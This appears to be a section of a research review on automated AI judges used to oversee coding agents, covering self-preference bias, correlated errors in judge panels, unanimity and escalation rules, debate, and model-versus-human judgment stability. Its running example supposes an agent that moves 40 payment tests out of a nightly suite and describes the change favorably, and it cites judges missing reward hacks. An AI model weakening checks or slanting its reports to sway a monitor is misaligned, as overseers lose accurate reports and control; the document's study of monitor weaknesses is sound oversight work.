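To measure a judge's preference for its own model family, an evaluator has to separate that preference from the quality of the family's work. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open models, and no judge saw its own text. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, which may partly explain why Qwen judges seemed at first to favor Qwen's answers by 16 percentage points while Yi judges showed almost no family preference.

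The researchers then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with a Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other judges. Yi's won 49.7% with a Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Both families gained about 7.6 points from having their own judge. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

An undecided judge would give each side 50%, which could explain the result for Yi but not for Qwen. Familiarity may explain part of the effect, because text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although the researchers don't treat that as proof that familiarity causes the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

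### Three ways to ask about the 40 tests

The team could put the disclosure test to the agent itself, to a fresh copy of the same model or to a different model.

After the agent moves the tests, it is asked in the same conversation, "Would the team approve of this if told plainly?" Its answer is vulnerable to self-attribution bias, but asking can still catch some problems, as it did when METR questioned o3 about its graphics program.

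Asking an agent again may not help if it can see its earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities, then let it reconsider. The model changed 32.5% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the model received no new advice, it never changed its answer.

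The agent may still know facts that an outside judge would have to search for, such as which tests cover payments. The team can ask the agent to list what it changed and what those tests check, compare the list with the record, and have a separate judge give the verdict.

The team can use a fresh copy of the agent's model as the judge. They start a new conversation and put the record in the user's message, without the agent's prose. Khullar and colleagues recommend a new context because it avoids the self-attribution they found. But the copy has the same knowledge and standards as the agent. If the agent moved the tests because it undervalues slow tests, the copy may approve the move for the same reason.

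Tsui found that models caught only 4.3–10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when the same errors appeared in a user's message. The models may have been unable to recognize the rest regardless of where they appeared.

A judge from a different model family than the agent avoids self-preference and family preference, and it may notice things the agent's model tends to miss. In *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026), developers had Claude Code write the software and OpenAI's Codex review it in a fresh context. The reviews exposed assumptions that had not been examined during the work. Because the developers changed both the model and the context, we can't tell which change helped.

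A judge from a different company is not necessarily independent. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on other models' outputs. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) requires the system to be able to show that the reviewer received all the material and returned a usable answer. Using another company's judge does not help protect the payment tests if that judge never sees them.

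The different model may also be worse at judging, so the team should measure its errors before choosing it. Suppose models A and B each produce 100 methods that the principal would reject, and fresh copies of both models judge all 200. The table shows the false approvals.

| Judge | Methods by A | Methods by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% |
| B | 22% | 24% |

Judge A's approval rate for A's bad methods is 8 points higher than judge B's, and judge B's approval rate for B's bad methods is 4 points higher than judge A's. The average, 6 points, estimates how much more often a judge wrongly approves its own model's methods. Averaging cancels any difference in the judges' overall leniency, and comparing verdicts on the same methods cancels differences in how hard the methods are to judge.

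The 6 points reflect both favoritism and shared mistakes, but the team needs to avoid both. In this example, judge B is the better choice for A's work (22% false approvals against judge A's 30%), and judge A is better for B's work (20% against judge B's 24%). The team should also compare false blocks. A mixed panel could use both judges. To measure self-attribution bias separately, the team can have A judge its own methods in their original conversations and compare those verdicts with the fresh copy's.

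## Combining several verdicts

An evaluator can combine verdicts from a panel of judges from two model families, from several runs of one judge, from several wordings of the description, or from both orders of the options. Each combination removes a different kind of error.

| Verdicts combined | What this removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on the same input | Random variation | Every bias of the judge |
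| Several wordings of the description | Differences between those wordings | Any slant or omission the wordings share |
| Both orders of the options | The effect of order, if it is equal and opposite in the two orders | The effects of wording, length and authorship |
| Judges from different models | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that most of the models make |

None of these methods removes a bias that all the verdicts share. If every wording leaves out the payment tests, twenty verdicts contain no more information about payments than one.

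Taking the majority of repeated readings can increase the effect of wording. Suppose a judge approves the move of the 40 tests in 40% of readings of the plain description and 80% of readings of the favorable one. With a majority vote over five readings, the chance of approval falls to 32% for the plain wording and rises to 94% for the favorable one. The verdict for each wording is steadier, but the gap between them grows from 40 to 62 percentage points. Averaging the approval rates for the two wordings instead gives 60%, whichever wording the agent used in its report.

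Averages also keep information that a count of votes discards. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer before it writes one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average score under these probabilities with the single most likely score. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges that are now old. When a judge answers without reasoning first, a single call can return its probability of answering "APPROVE", which is the approval rate that repeated runs can only estimate. Not every provider reveals these probabilities.

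### The jury formula

The case for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. Three independent jurors who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.896.

Jurors usually don't err independently. Error correlation measures how far several verdicts tend to be wrong on the same cases, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a formula that takes it into account. Each case has its own probability q that a juror judges it correctly, and q varies between cases according to a beta distribution:

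q ~ Beta(α, β), where α = ps, β = (1 − p)s and s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the average accuracy of one juror and ρ is the error correlation. If ρ is close to 1, q is close to 0 or 1 in almost every case, so the jurors are nearly always all right or all wrong together. If ρ is close to 0, q is close to p in every case. The number of correct votes among K jurors then follows a beta-binomial distribution:

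P(k correct) = C(K, k) × B(α + k, β + K − k) / B(α, β)

C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from K, and B is the beta function. The jury's accuracy is the sum of the probabilities for every k that forms a majority.

If three jurors each have an accuracy of 0.80 and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, then s is 0.429, α is 0.343 and β is 0.086. All three jurors are right with probability 0.725 and exactly two with probability 0.080, so the majority is right with probability 0.805. This is half a percentage point better than a single juror, whereas three independent jurors would be 9.6 points better. Five jurors would reach only 0.807, compared with 0.942 if they were independent.

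For repeated runs of one judge, the evaluator can estimate the error correlation from the noise floor. With two possible verdicts, the model implies

noise floor = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

A judge with an accuracy of 0.80 and a noise floor of 6% has an error correlation of 1 − 0.06/0.32, or about 0.81. Such a judge gains little from repetition because it makes most of its mistakes nearly every time.

### Juries drawn from one model

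Yang and colleagues tested the formula with four sizes of the open model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. On 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, the error correlation was 0.944–0.972 when all jurors were the same Qwen3 model and 0.664–0.706 when all were the same MiniMax model. The researchers had increased the randomness of the jurors' answers, so the Qwen3 jurors' agreement was not just the result of a low-randomness setting.

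The formula's predictions of jury accuracy were typically off by 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM, another set of paired answers. Predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8 and 9.3 points. The formula had an advantage because the researchers estimated the error correlation from the same votes.

In one example, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one juror, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These scores are weak evidence of how much a good judge would gain from extra jurors. The model was right less than half the time, so a majority of independent votes should do worse than a single vote. The high error correlations are better evidence that repetition adds little.

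Stronger judges were less biased, but they still showed some bias. When the two LLMBar answers swapped places, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts and the MiniMax releases changed 11.7–14.7%. M2.7, the newest MiniMax release and the most accurate judge on PandaLM, had the highest MiniMax rate. With stronger judges, bias from meaningless padding fell from 54.7% to about 13%. Moving to the next model in a series rarely helped, though. Only two of 18 such comparisons showed a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models.

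More votes also can't make up for missing evidence. In *BenchShield* (2026), a judge read each agent's log three times without seeing how the scoring system had produced the reward. The majority verdict missed 65% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

### Juries of different models

Yang and colleagues also combined different models, and these juries did worse than independent errors would predict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the shortfall by calculating how many independent votes a panel is worth:

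effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine verdicts equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

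Rewording the instructions, reversing the labels and adding randomness each left the nine-judge panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 1.9. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been. More complex ways of weighting the votes barely helped. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

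*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models. The table shows its results on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench, a set with reference verdicts.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
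| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies shared the most errors, yet their majority was the most accurate. An evaluator who chose the panel with the most effective votes would have picked a less accurate one. On 300 safety comparisons, however, the full panel of 11 scored 71.3%, against 68.0% for those three judges.

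Wrong reference labels may explain part of the high correlation, because a wrong label turns every correct verdict on that case into a measured error. Suppose several judges are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Their measured accuracy would be about 92%, and their measured error correlation would be about 0.33.

The average correlation can also hide a group of judges that make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias supported the worse answer. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though more of its majority verdicts were wrong. An evaluator should therefore also check which judges share errors.

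It is unclear how much mixing model families helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Kohli found that the correlation differed by only 0.05 between same-family and mixed-family pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all mixed-family.

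### Approving only if both wordings pass

A majority vote gives false approvals and false blocks equal weight. If false approvals do more harm, the evaluator can have the judge assess both a plain and a favorable description of the method, and approve it only if both pass. A favorable description then cannot overturn a rejection of the plain one.

Suppose the judge has a 10% false-approval rate and a 10% false-block rate on each wording, and the error correlation between the wordings is 0.5. For an error rate e, the chance that both verdicts are wrong is

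e² + ρe(1 − e) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

A method the principal would reject now passes only if both verdicts are wrong, so false approvals fall from 10% to 5.5%. A method the principal would approve fails if either verdict is wrong, so false blocks rise from 10% to 14.5% (10% + 10% − 5.5%). If the errors were independent, false approvals would be 1% and false blocks 19%. If the errors were identical, both rates would stay at 10%.

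*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested the same trade-off with three models instead of two wordings. The models graded 1,000 proofs that experts had already graded. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Rule | Passed proofs that experts failed (of 659) | Failed proofs that experts passed (of 341) |
|---|---|---|
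| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 63 (9.6%) | 64 (18.8%) |
| Majority of three models | 107 (16.2%) | 30 (8.8%) |
| All three must pass the proof | 45 (6.8%) | 76 (22.3%) |

Requiring unanimity more than halved the false passes compared with a majority vote, but more than doubled the false failures. Much of this strictness came from DeepSeek, the strictest of the three models, which on its own was already much closer to the unanimous rule than to the majority vote.

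Unanimity was also the most stable rule. Over four runs on 200 proofs, its agreement with the experts had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2–2.4 points for the more variable individual judges. This measures only the stability of the overall score, so verdicts on individual proofs could still have changed between runs.

An evaluator who is more worried about false blocks can reverse the rule and reject a method only if every judge rejects it. In tests by Deshpande and colleagues, all the judges flagged the same harmless coding run as a hack in only 3.5% of cases. However, this rule leads to more false approvals.

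### Sending disagreements to a person

The evaluator can also have a person decide whenever the two wordings get different verdicts. For equal error rates, the share of cases this sends to a person is

2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

In the example above, the two verdicts disagree on 9% of methods, and a person reviews those. If the principal would approve 900 of 1,000 methods, the person reviews 81 acceptable methods and 9 unacceptable ones. If the person decides all of them correctly, false blocks fall from about 131 under the unanimity rule to about 50. The five or six false approvals remain because both verdicts wrongly approved those methods.

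Having few cases to send to a person can be a sign that the verdicts share errors. If the error correlation were 0.9, only 1.8% of cases would go to a person, but 9.1% of the unacceptable methods would still pass. To find shared errors, someone also has to review cases on which the verdicts agree. In the original example, about 775 methods get two approvals, and fewer than 1% of these are false. A random sample of 100 would contain less than one false approval on average, so the evaluator needs to review a large sample or focus on risky methods, such as those that reduce testing.

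Low confidence, like disagreement between verdicts, can also be a reason to withhold a verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses cases with human labels to set a confidence threshold, so that the accepted verdicts reach a chosen level of agreement with people. On one set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict on nearly 80% of the cases. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labeled ones.

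The share of cases that need a second judge also depends heavily on the type of case. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used JEV, a cheap judge that returns only probabilities, and sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. They sent 25% of the pairs from RewardBench, 65% from the harder JudgeBench and 74% in a later test on two new sets. A team that planned its reviewers' time from the RewardBench figure would have needed almost three times as much on the new sets.

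Most verdicts that depended on the order of the answers had low confidence. JEV changed 95 of 1,850 verdicts when the answers swapped places, and it had been at least 90% confident in only three of them. Confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written, because JEV was then more often highly confident in a wrong verdict. Elaborate writing is also a risk when an agent describes its own method.

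A person may be more useful than another model for catching a model's confident errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three language-model judges repeated JEV's answer in 96% of their verdicts on its most confident errors, compared with the 50% that independent errors would produce. Passing JEV's uncertain cases to one of these judges mainly saved money. Even with the best possible threshold, it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

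### Letting judges discuss a case

In multi-agent judging, models read one another's verdicts before the final decision. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether this amplifies bias. In their debates, one model gave a verdict, a critic responded and the first model could then revise its verdict. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree. The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after each of four changes:

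- The two answers swapped places.
- One answer became longer.
- The prompt said that most people preferred one of the answers.
- The prompt told the models to reason before judging.

Debate made verdicts less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. When GPT-4o-mini debated another copy of itself on MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap fell from 79.3% to 66.7% in one round and was 64.8% after three. For DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, the share fell from 82.1% to 71.7% over three rounds.

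Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but added random variation could explain part of the drop in consistency. A debate involves several generated messages, any of which can change the outcome, and the consistency rate does not subtract the noise floor. Consistency fell for all four changes, which fits either explanation. An evaluator could separate the two by measuring the noise floor of whole debates.

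The choice of critic also mattered. With a critic modified to remove its position bias, 83.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped after three rounds of debate, slightly more than without a debate. Another arrangement uses a meta-judge, which reads several independent verdicts and either picks one or writes its own. The meta-judge's overall consistency was usually within 2 percentage points of a single judge's.

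Yang and colleagues found large gains in accuracy when a weak judge debated a strong one. Qwen3-4B improved by 24.3 points after debates with GLM-5.1 and reached 89.7% on LLMBar. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself, so using it alone would have been simpler and just as accurate. The software recorded any unreadable first-round answer as a vote for the first option, so part of the gain may come from fixing formatting errors. Yang and colleagues did not save the raw answers, so they could not check this.

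### Estimating a bias and correcting for it

An evaluator can also estimate each bias and subtract it. Researchers at AISI developed a general method for this, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skewed Score* and which a 2026 conference paper, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presents in a newer version. It extends the kind of regression that corrected AlpacaEval for length. For the disclosure test, the regression might be:

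P(approve) = logistic(method + judge + wording + length + own work)

The method term represents how acceptable the method is, and the judge term represents how lenient a particular judge or person is. The other terms represent the effects of favorable wording, extra length and judging one's own work. The regression is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term, which shows when the data are too sparse to establish a bias.

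Suppose the regression estimates that favorable wording adds 0.8 to the log-odds of approval, and a judge approves a favorably worded method 70% of the time. A 70% approval rate is log-odds of about 0.85. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.05, or about 51% approval, so the evaluator would treat the case as undecided and could send it to a person.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues also use the regression to explain why graders disagree. In one example, people consistently gave higher scores than the automated grader. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's average leniency, so most of the disagreement came from a constant difference in strictness. The examples illustrate the method on simulated data with known biases and don't measure how well it corrects real judges.

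The correction has two limits when used for approval checks. It subtracts the average effect of a bias, but the effect differs from case to case. Without human verdicts, the regression can only compare judges with one another, so if every judge is too lenient, it will attribute the extra approvals to the methods.

The corrections also need testing on real data for each bias. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their correction for position bias to differences in length or formatting between two answers, but leave testing its reliability to future work.

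If the evaluator only needs an overall approval rate, a small set of human verdicts may be enough. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) combines many verdicts from a judge with a planned sample of human ones, and gives a way to calculate how many of each to collect. In the simplest version of this idea, a judge approves 80% of 2,000 methods, and people review a random 100 of them. If the judge approved 82 of those 100 and the people approved 75, subtracting the 7-point difference from 80% gives a corrected rate of 73% for the full set. This doesn't identify which of the other 1,900 verdicts are wrong.

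## Whether an automated judge is steadier than a person

A judge's flip rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. People also change their moral judgments when a case is reworded, and sometimes when it is repeated unchanged, so the comparison needs to measure how often people do each.

### How far wording moves people

Most of the research on people concerns valence framing, which describes the same outcome as a gain or a loss. The best-known example is the disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programs. The first has a certain outcome, which one group reads as "200 people will be saved" and another as "400 people will die". The second is a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In the group that read about people being saved,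 72% chose the certain program, compared with 22% in the group that read about deaths.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. It measured the framing effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Where separate groups read the positive and negative versions, d was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.57. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published literature, and adding 93 hypothetical results to correct for this lowered d to 0.22.

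If judgments follow a bell curve and the approval rates for the two wordings are equally far above and below 50%, a d of 0.50 is the difference between 40% and 60% approval, and a d of 0.22 is the difference between 46% and 54%. The original disease problem, though famous, is far from typical, with a d of about 1.4 on the same scale.

The effect varied widely between experiments. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.32, so about 95% of them would lie between −0.1 and 1.1. At the low end of that range, wording has no effect or a slightly reversed one. The average effect was similar for students and other adults, for online and laboratory studies, and whether or not lives were at stake.

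A difference between groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their minds. In the disease problem, the difference was 50 percentage points. If everyone had judged both versions independently, at least 50% would have switched, and as many as 94% could have if the 72% who chose the certain program in one version and the 22% who chose it in the other were entirely different people. McDonald and colleagues criticize an earlier meta-analysis for subtracting one group's percentage from the other's and concluding that about 80% of people's judgments stay the same.

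Some critics reply that supposedly equivalent wordings convey different information. "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400, much as "the nightly suite now finishes in eight minutes" omits the 40 tests. McDonald and colleagues accept that this objection may hold for some scenarios and would need checking case by case. If it does hold, part of the effect in people is a reasonable response to what the text implies.

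### How often people change their answer to the same question

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) measured how much people's moral judgments vary when they rate nearly identical cases twice. In the study, 288 people read six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five and rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it. They rated the same dilemmas again 6–8 days later with only the characters' names changed, which made the stories harder to recognize.

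The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, which is more than a slight shift around the midpoint. The share of reversals ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six judgments.

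The researchers asked the participants back for a third round to check whether they had changed their ratings for good reasons, such as further thought or a conversation with a friend, and 241 completed it with valid answers. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, which doesn't fit a considered change of mind. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about a dilemma had changed their view of it, and they made about a fifth of the reversals.

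Some of the instability may come from the survey itself. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that participants might take an online dilemma less seriously than a real decision. A principal who has to live with the result may be more consistent.

### Models and people on the same dilemmas

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 the same dilemmas as the 285, 474 and 491 people in three surveys. The first survey had 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good.

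The models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they more often endorsed doing nothing. Most of them also had a bias toward answering "no" that people lacked, so their advice changed with the way the question was put. Both results held in the third survey, which used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some of the figures:

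| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between "yes" and "no" versions of a question | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |
| Chose to help others when helping meant acting | About half | About half |
| Chose to help others when helping meant doing nothing | About half | 99.25% |

Omission bias could affect a disclosure judge even if the question is always worded the same way. One agent might move the payment tests out of the nightly run. Another might notice that nobody had ever scheduled them and do nothing. The principal could object to both, but a judge biased toward inaction would be more likely to approve the second.

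The biases probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The chatbot version had both biases, while the version without this training and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. The researchers tested this explanation on only one model family.

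The results of comparisons like this one depend on how the researcher presents the options. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered models' answers. They conclude that earlier claims about how closely models match people's moral judgments do not hold up.

The size of a framing effect also depends on the example. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording of one prompt raised the share of responses choosing option B from 4.3% to 68.8%. That 64.5-point shift is larger than the one in the disease problem, but it comes from a single pair of prompts that no people answered, so it can't show that models are generally less steady than people.

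### What goes into a yes or a no

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, replies to Cheung and colleagues using mostly their dilemmas. Huang accepts that the models' answers shift but argues that the shift has several causes, which can't be separated by reversing the question. When a model answers "no", it gives a verdict, uses a particular word and usually picks the second option on the list. Any of these could explain a preference for "no".

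Let p₁ be the chance that a judge endorses a method when "yes" means endorsement, as in "Would the principal approve?" Let p₂ be the chance when "no" means endorsement, as in "Would the principal reject?" Then

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂

Stance and bias both range from −1 to 1. Suppose a judge endorses moving the 40 tests in 50% of readings with the first question and 90% with the second. Its stance is 0.4, so it favors the move, and its bias is −0.4, so it leans toward answering "no". An evaluator who asked only the first question would conclude that the judge was undecided.

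Comparing "yes or no" with "no or yes" separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" listed first and an implied value of about −0.49 with "no" first. The average, −0.70, comes from the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, comes from the last position.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the same test, at −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and balanced their order and meaning. Luna was 42 percentage points more likely to endorse an action when endorsing it meant affirming the statement in the question than when it meant denying the statement. Huang calls this bias verdict attachment, and the yes-or-no test could hide it.

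The result depended on how Huang reversed the question. The main test swapped "approve" for "oppose". In a follow-up that rewrote the whole question, Luna's verdict attachment fell from 42 points to 13, with a confidence interval that included zero. Luna showed a bias toward the word "no" instead. An evaluator therefore has to test the exact questions the judge will answer.

The full study covered ten models in 23 configurations and 1.35 million responses. Every configuration had at least one bias whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. This alone is weak evidence, because Huang estimated about a dozen quantities for each configuration and some intervals would exclude zero by chance. The large values for Sonnet 4.5 and Luna are much harder to attribute to chance. Newer models were not consistently better, although every component was small for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

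Huang's reply changes the explanation of the models' bias. But Huang didn't survey people, so the reply doesn't affect the finding by Cheung and colleagues that people mostly lack this bias.

### Why the choice of cases affects the comparison

Huang also fitted a model of how much the form of a question matters in each dilemma:

P(endorse) = logistic((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, which Huang measured separately with ratings. The wording has an effect of size m, and the sign of that effect depends on which version the model reads. The last term, s, is small for a decisive model and large for a hesitant one.

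As with the Reddit posts, the same push changes more verdicts when the model is nearly undecided. If m is 0.1 and s is 0.2, the endorsement rates for the two versions would differ by 24 points at a stance of 0 but by only 2 points at a stance of 0.8.

A judge can look steady just because few of the test cases were difficult for it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still had little word or position bias, so it passed a demanding test. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three, so its small overall bias is much weaker evidence of steadiness.

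A dilemma that divides people may be easy for a model, which complicates any comparison between the two. In Huang's data, models' stances shared on average only about half of their variance with people's choices. To compare a judge with a principal fairly, an evaluator needs some cases that are borderline for the judge and others that are borderline for the principal, and should report the two sets separately.

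### Writing the verdict in free text

Huang avoided many of these biases by having models read a dilemma with two possible courses of action and write their decisions in their own words, without labels or fixed answers. Another model then recorded which course each had chosen, or that it had made no clear choice.

Two models from different families recorded the choice made in each response, and both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored (kappa 0.985) and never recorded opposite choices for the same response. The choices had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' separate ratings of the same dilemmas.

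Free-form answers worked much less well for van Nuenen and Sachdeva than for Huang, because their models often gave no verdict on Reddit conflicts. Huang's prompts named two courses of action, which probably made the answers easier to classify. A disclosure judge could similarly write a sentence saying whether the principal would accept or object to the method, and a second model could classify it as approval, rejection or "cannot tell".

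### Asking models again

Huang collected answers from three models to identical prompts given days or weeks apart. The table compares the models with the people in the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong.

| Who answered | Time between answers | Answers that reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 2.5% |
| People | 6–8 days | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3–14 days | 14.4% |

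The comparison is rough, because the dilemmas were not all the same and people could choose a neutral midpoint. If we leave out ratings that moved onto or off the midpoint, at least 16% of people's remaining judgments reversed. The two Claude models reversed much less often, and Luna reversed about as often as people did. All three models answered without extended reasoning.

Sonnet 4.5, the steadiest model in the table, also had the largest yes-or-no bias of all 23 configurations. A model that answers "no" to nearly everything will repeat its answers reliably, so the bias probably explains part of Sonnet 4.5's low noise floor.

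Luna shows the opposite pattern. It changed 755 of 5,251 answers, but the changes in each direction canceled out almost exactly, so its average stance moved by 0.001 on the scale from −1 to 1.

A judge can also change over time for everyone who uses it. Huang reports that the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed over seven weeks under the same name, although Anthropic's documentation says the company does not update an existing version. An evaluator can detect such a change by giving the judge the same labeled cases at regular intervals.

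### When the context changes

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule, for example by smuggling an illegal medicine. They then made three types of change that go beyond rewording: they spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a family member.

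The study tested 22 models on up to 302 dilemmas and surveyed 132 people on 20 of them. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma. The table shows the average increase in the share of people who chose to break the rule.

| What changed | Increase among people |
|---|---|
| Explicit benefit | 8.3 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Family member instead of stranger | 12.2 points |

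Most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 points, also toward breaking the rule. The models were therefore about as easy to sway as people, but on average they responded most to the explicit benefit, which had the smallest effect on people. Sauter and Schirmer averaged each model's answers over three question formats and both orders of the options, so neither format nor order explains the result.

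A shift of this kind isn't necessarily an error. Many people think they owe more to their family than to a stranger, and stating a benefit can draw the reader's attention to something they had missed. The more useful question about an automated judge is whether it shifts on the same cases as the people it stands in for.

GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, the highest rate in the published comparison. When the context changed, its shifts in judgment correlated with people's at 0.40 for explicit benefits, 0.50 for vivid suffering and 0.28 for family members. OpenHermes 2.5, a small older model, agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas but had higher correlations for benefits (0.52) and suffering (0.61). Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can match people on the original dilemmas without matching their reactions to context.

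With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance, so several of these figures are compatible with no relationship. The conclusion still identifies a gap in how judges are usually validated. A judge might agree with the principal on plain descriptions, but give weight to an agent's added claim that the faster nightly suite will let developers fix customers' problems sooner, while the principal ignores it. Checking agreement on the plain descriptions would not reveal this difference.

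### Attention over a long session

People's attention also varies, and here the evidence strongly favors automation. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. They recorded whether the tester approved it, and separately ran the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

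The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published counts give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit can explain the decline, but the testers missed most of the commands even at the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people and don't show how any one person changed during a session.

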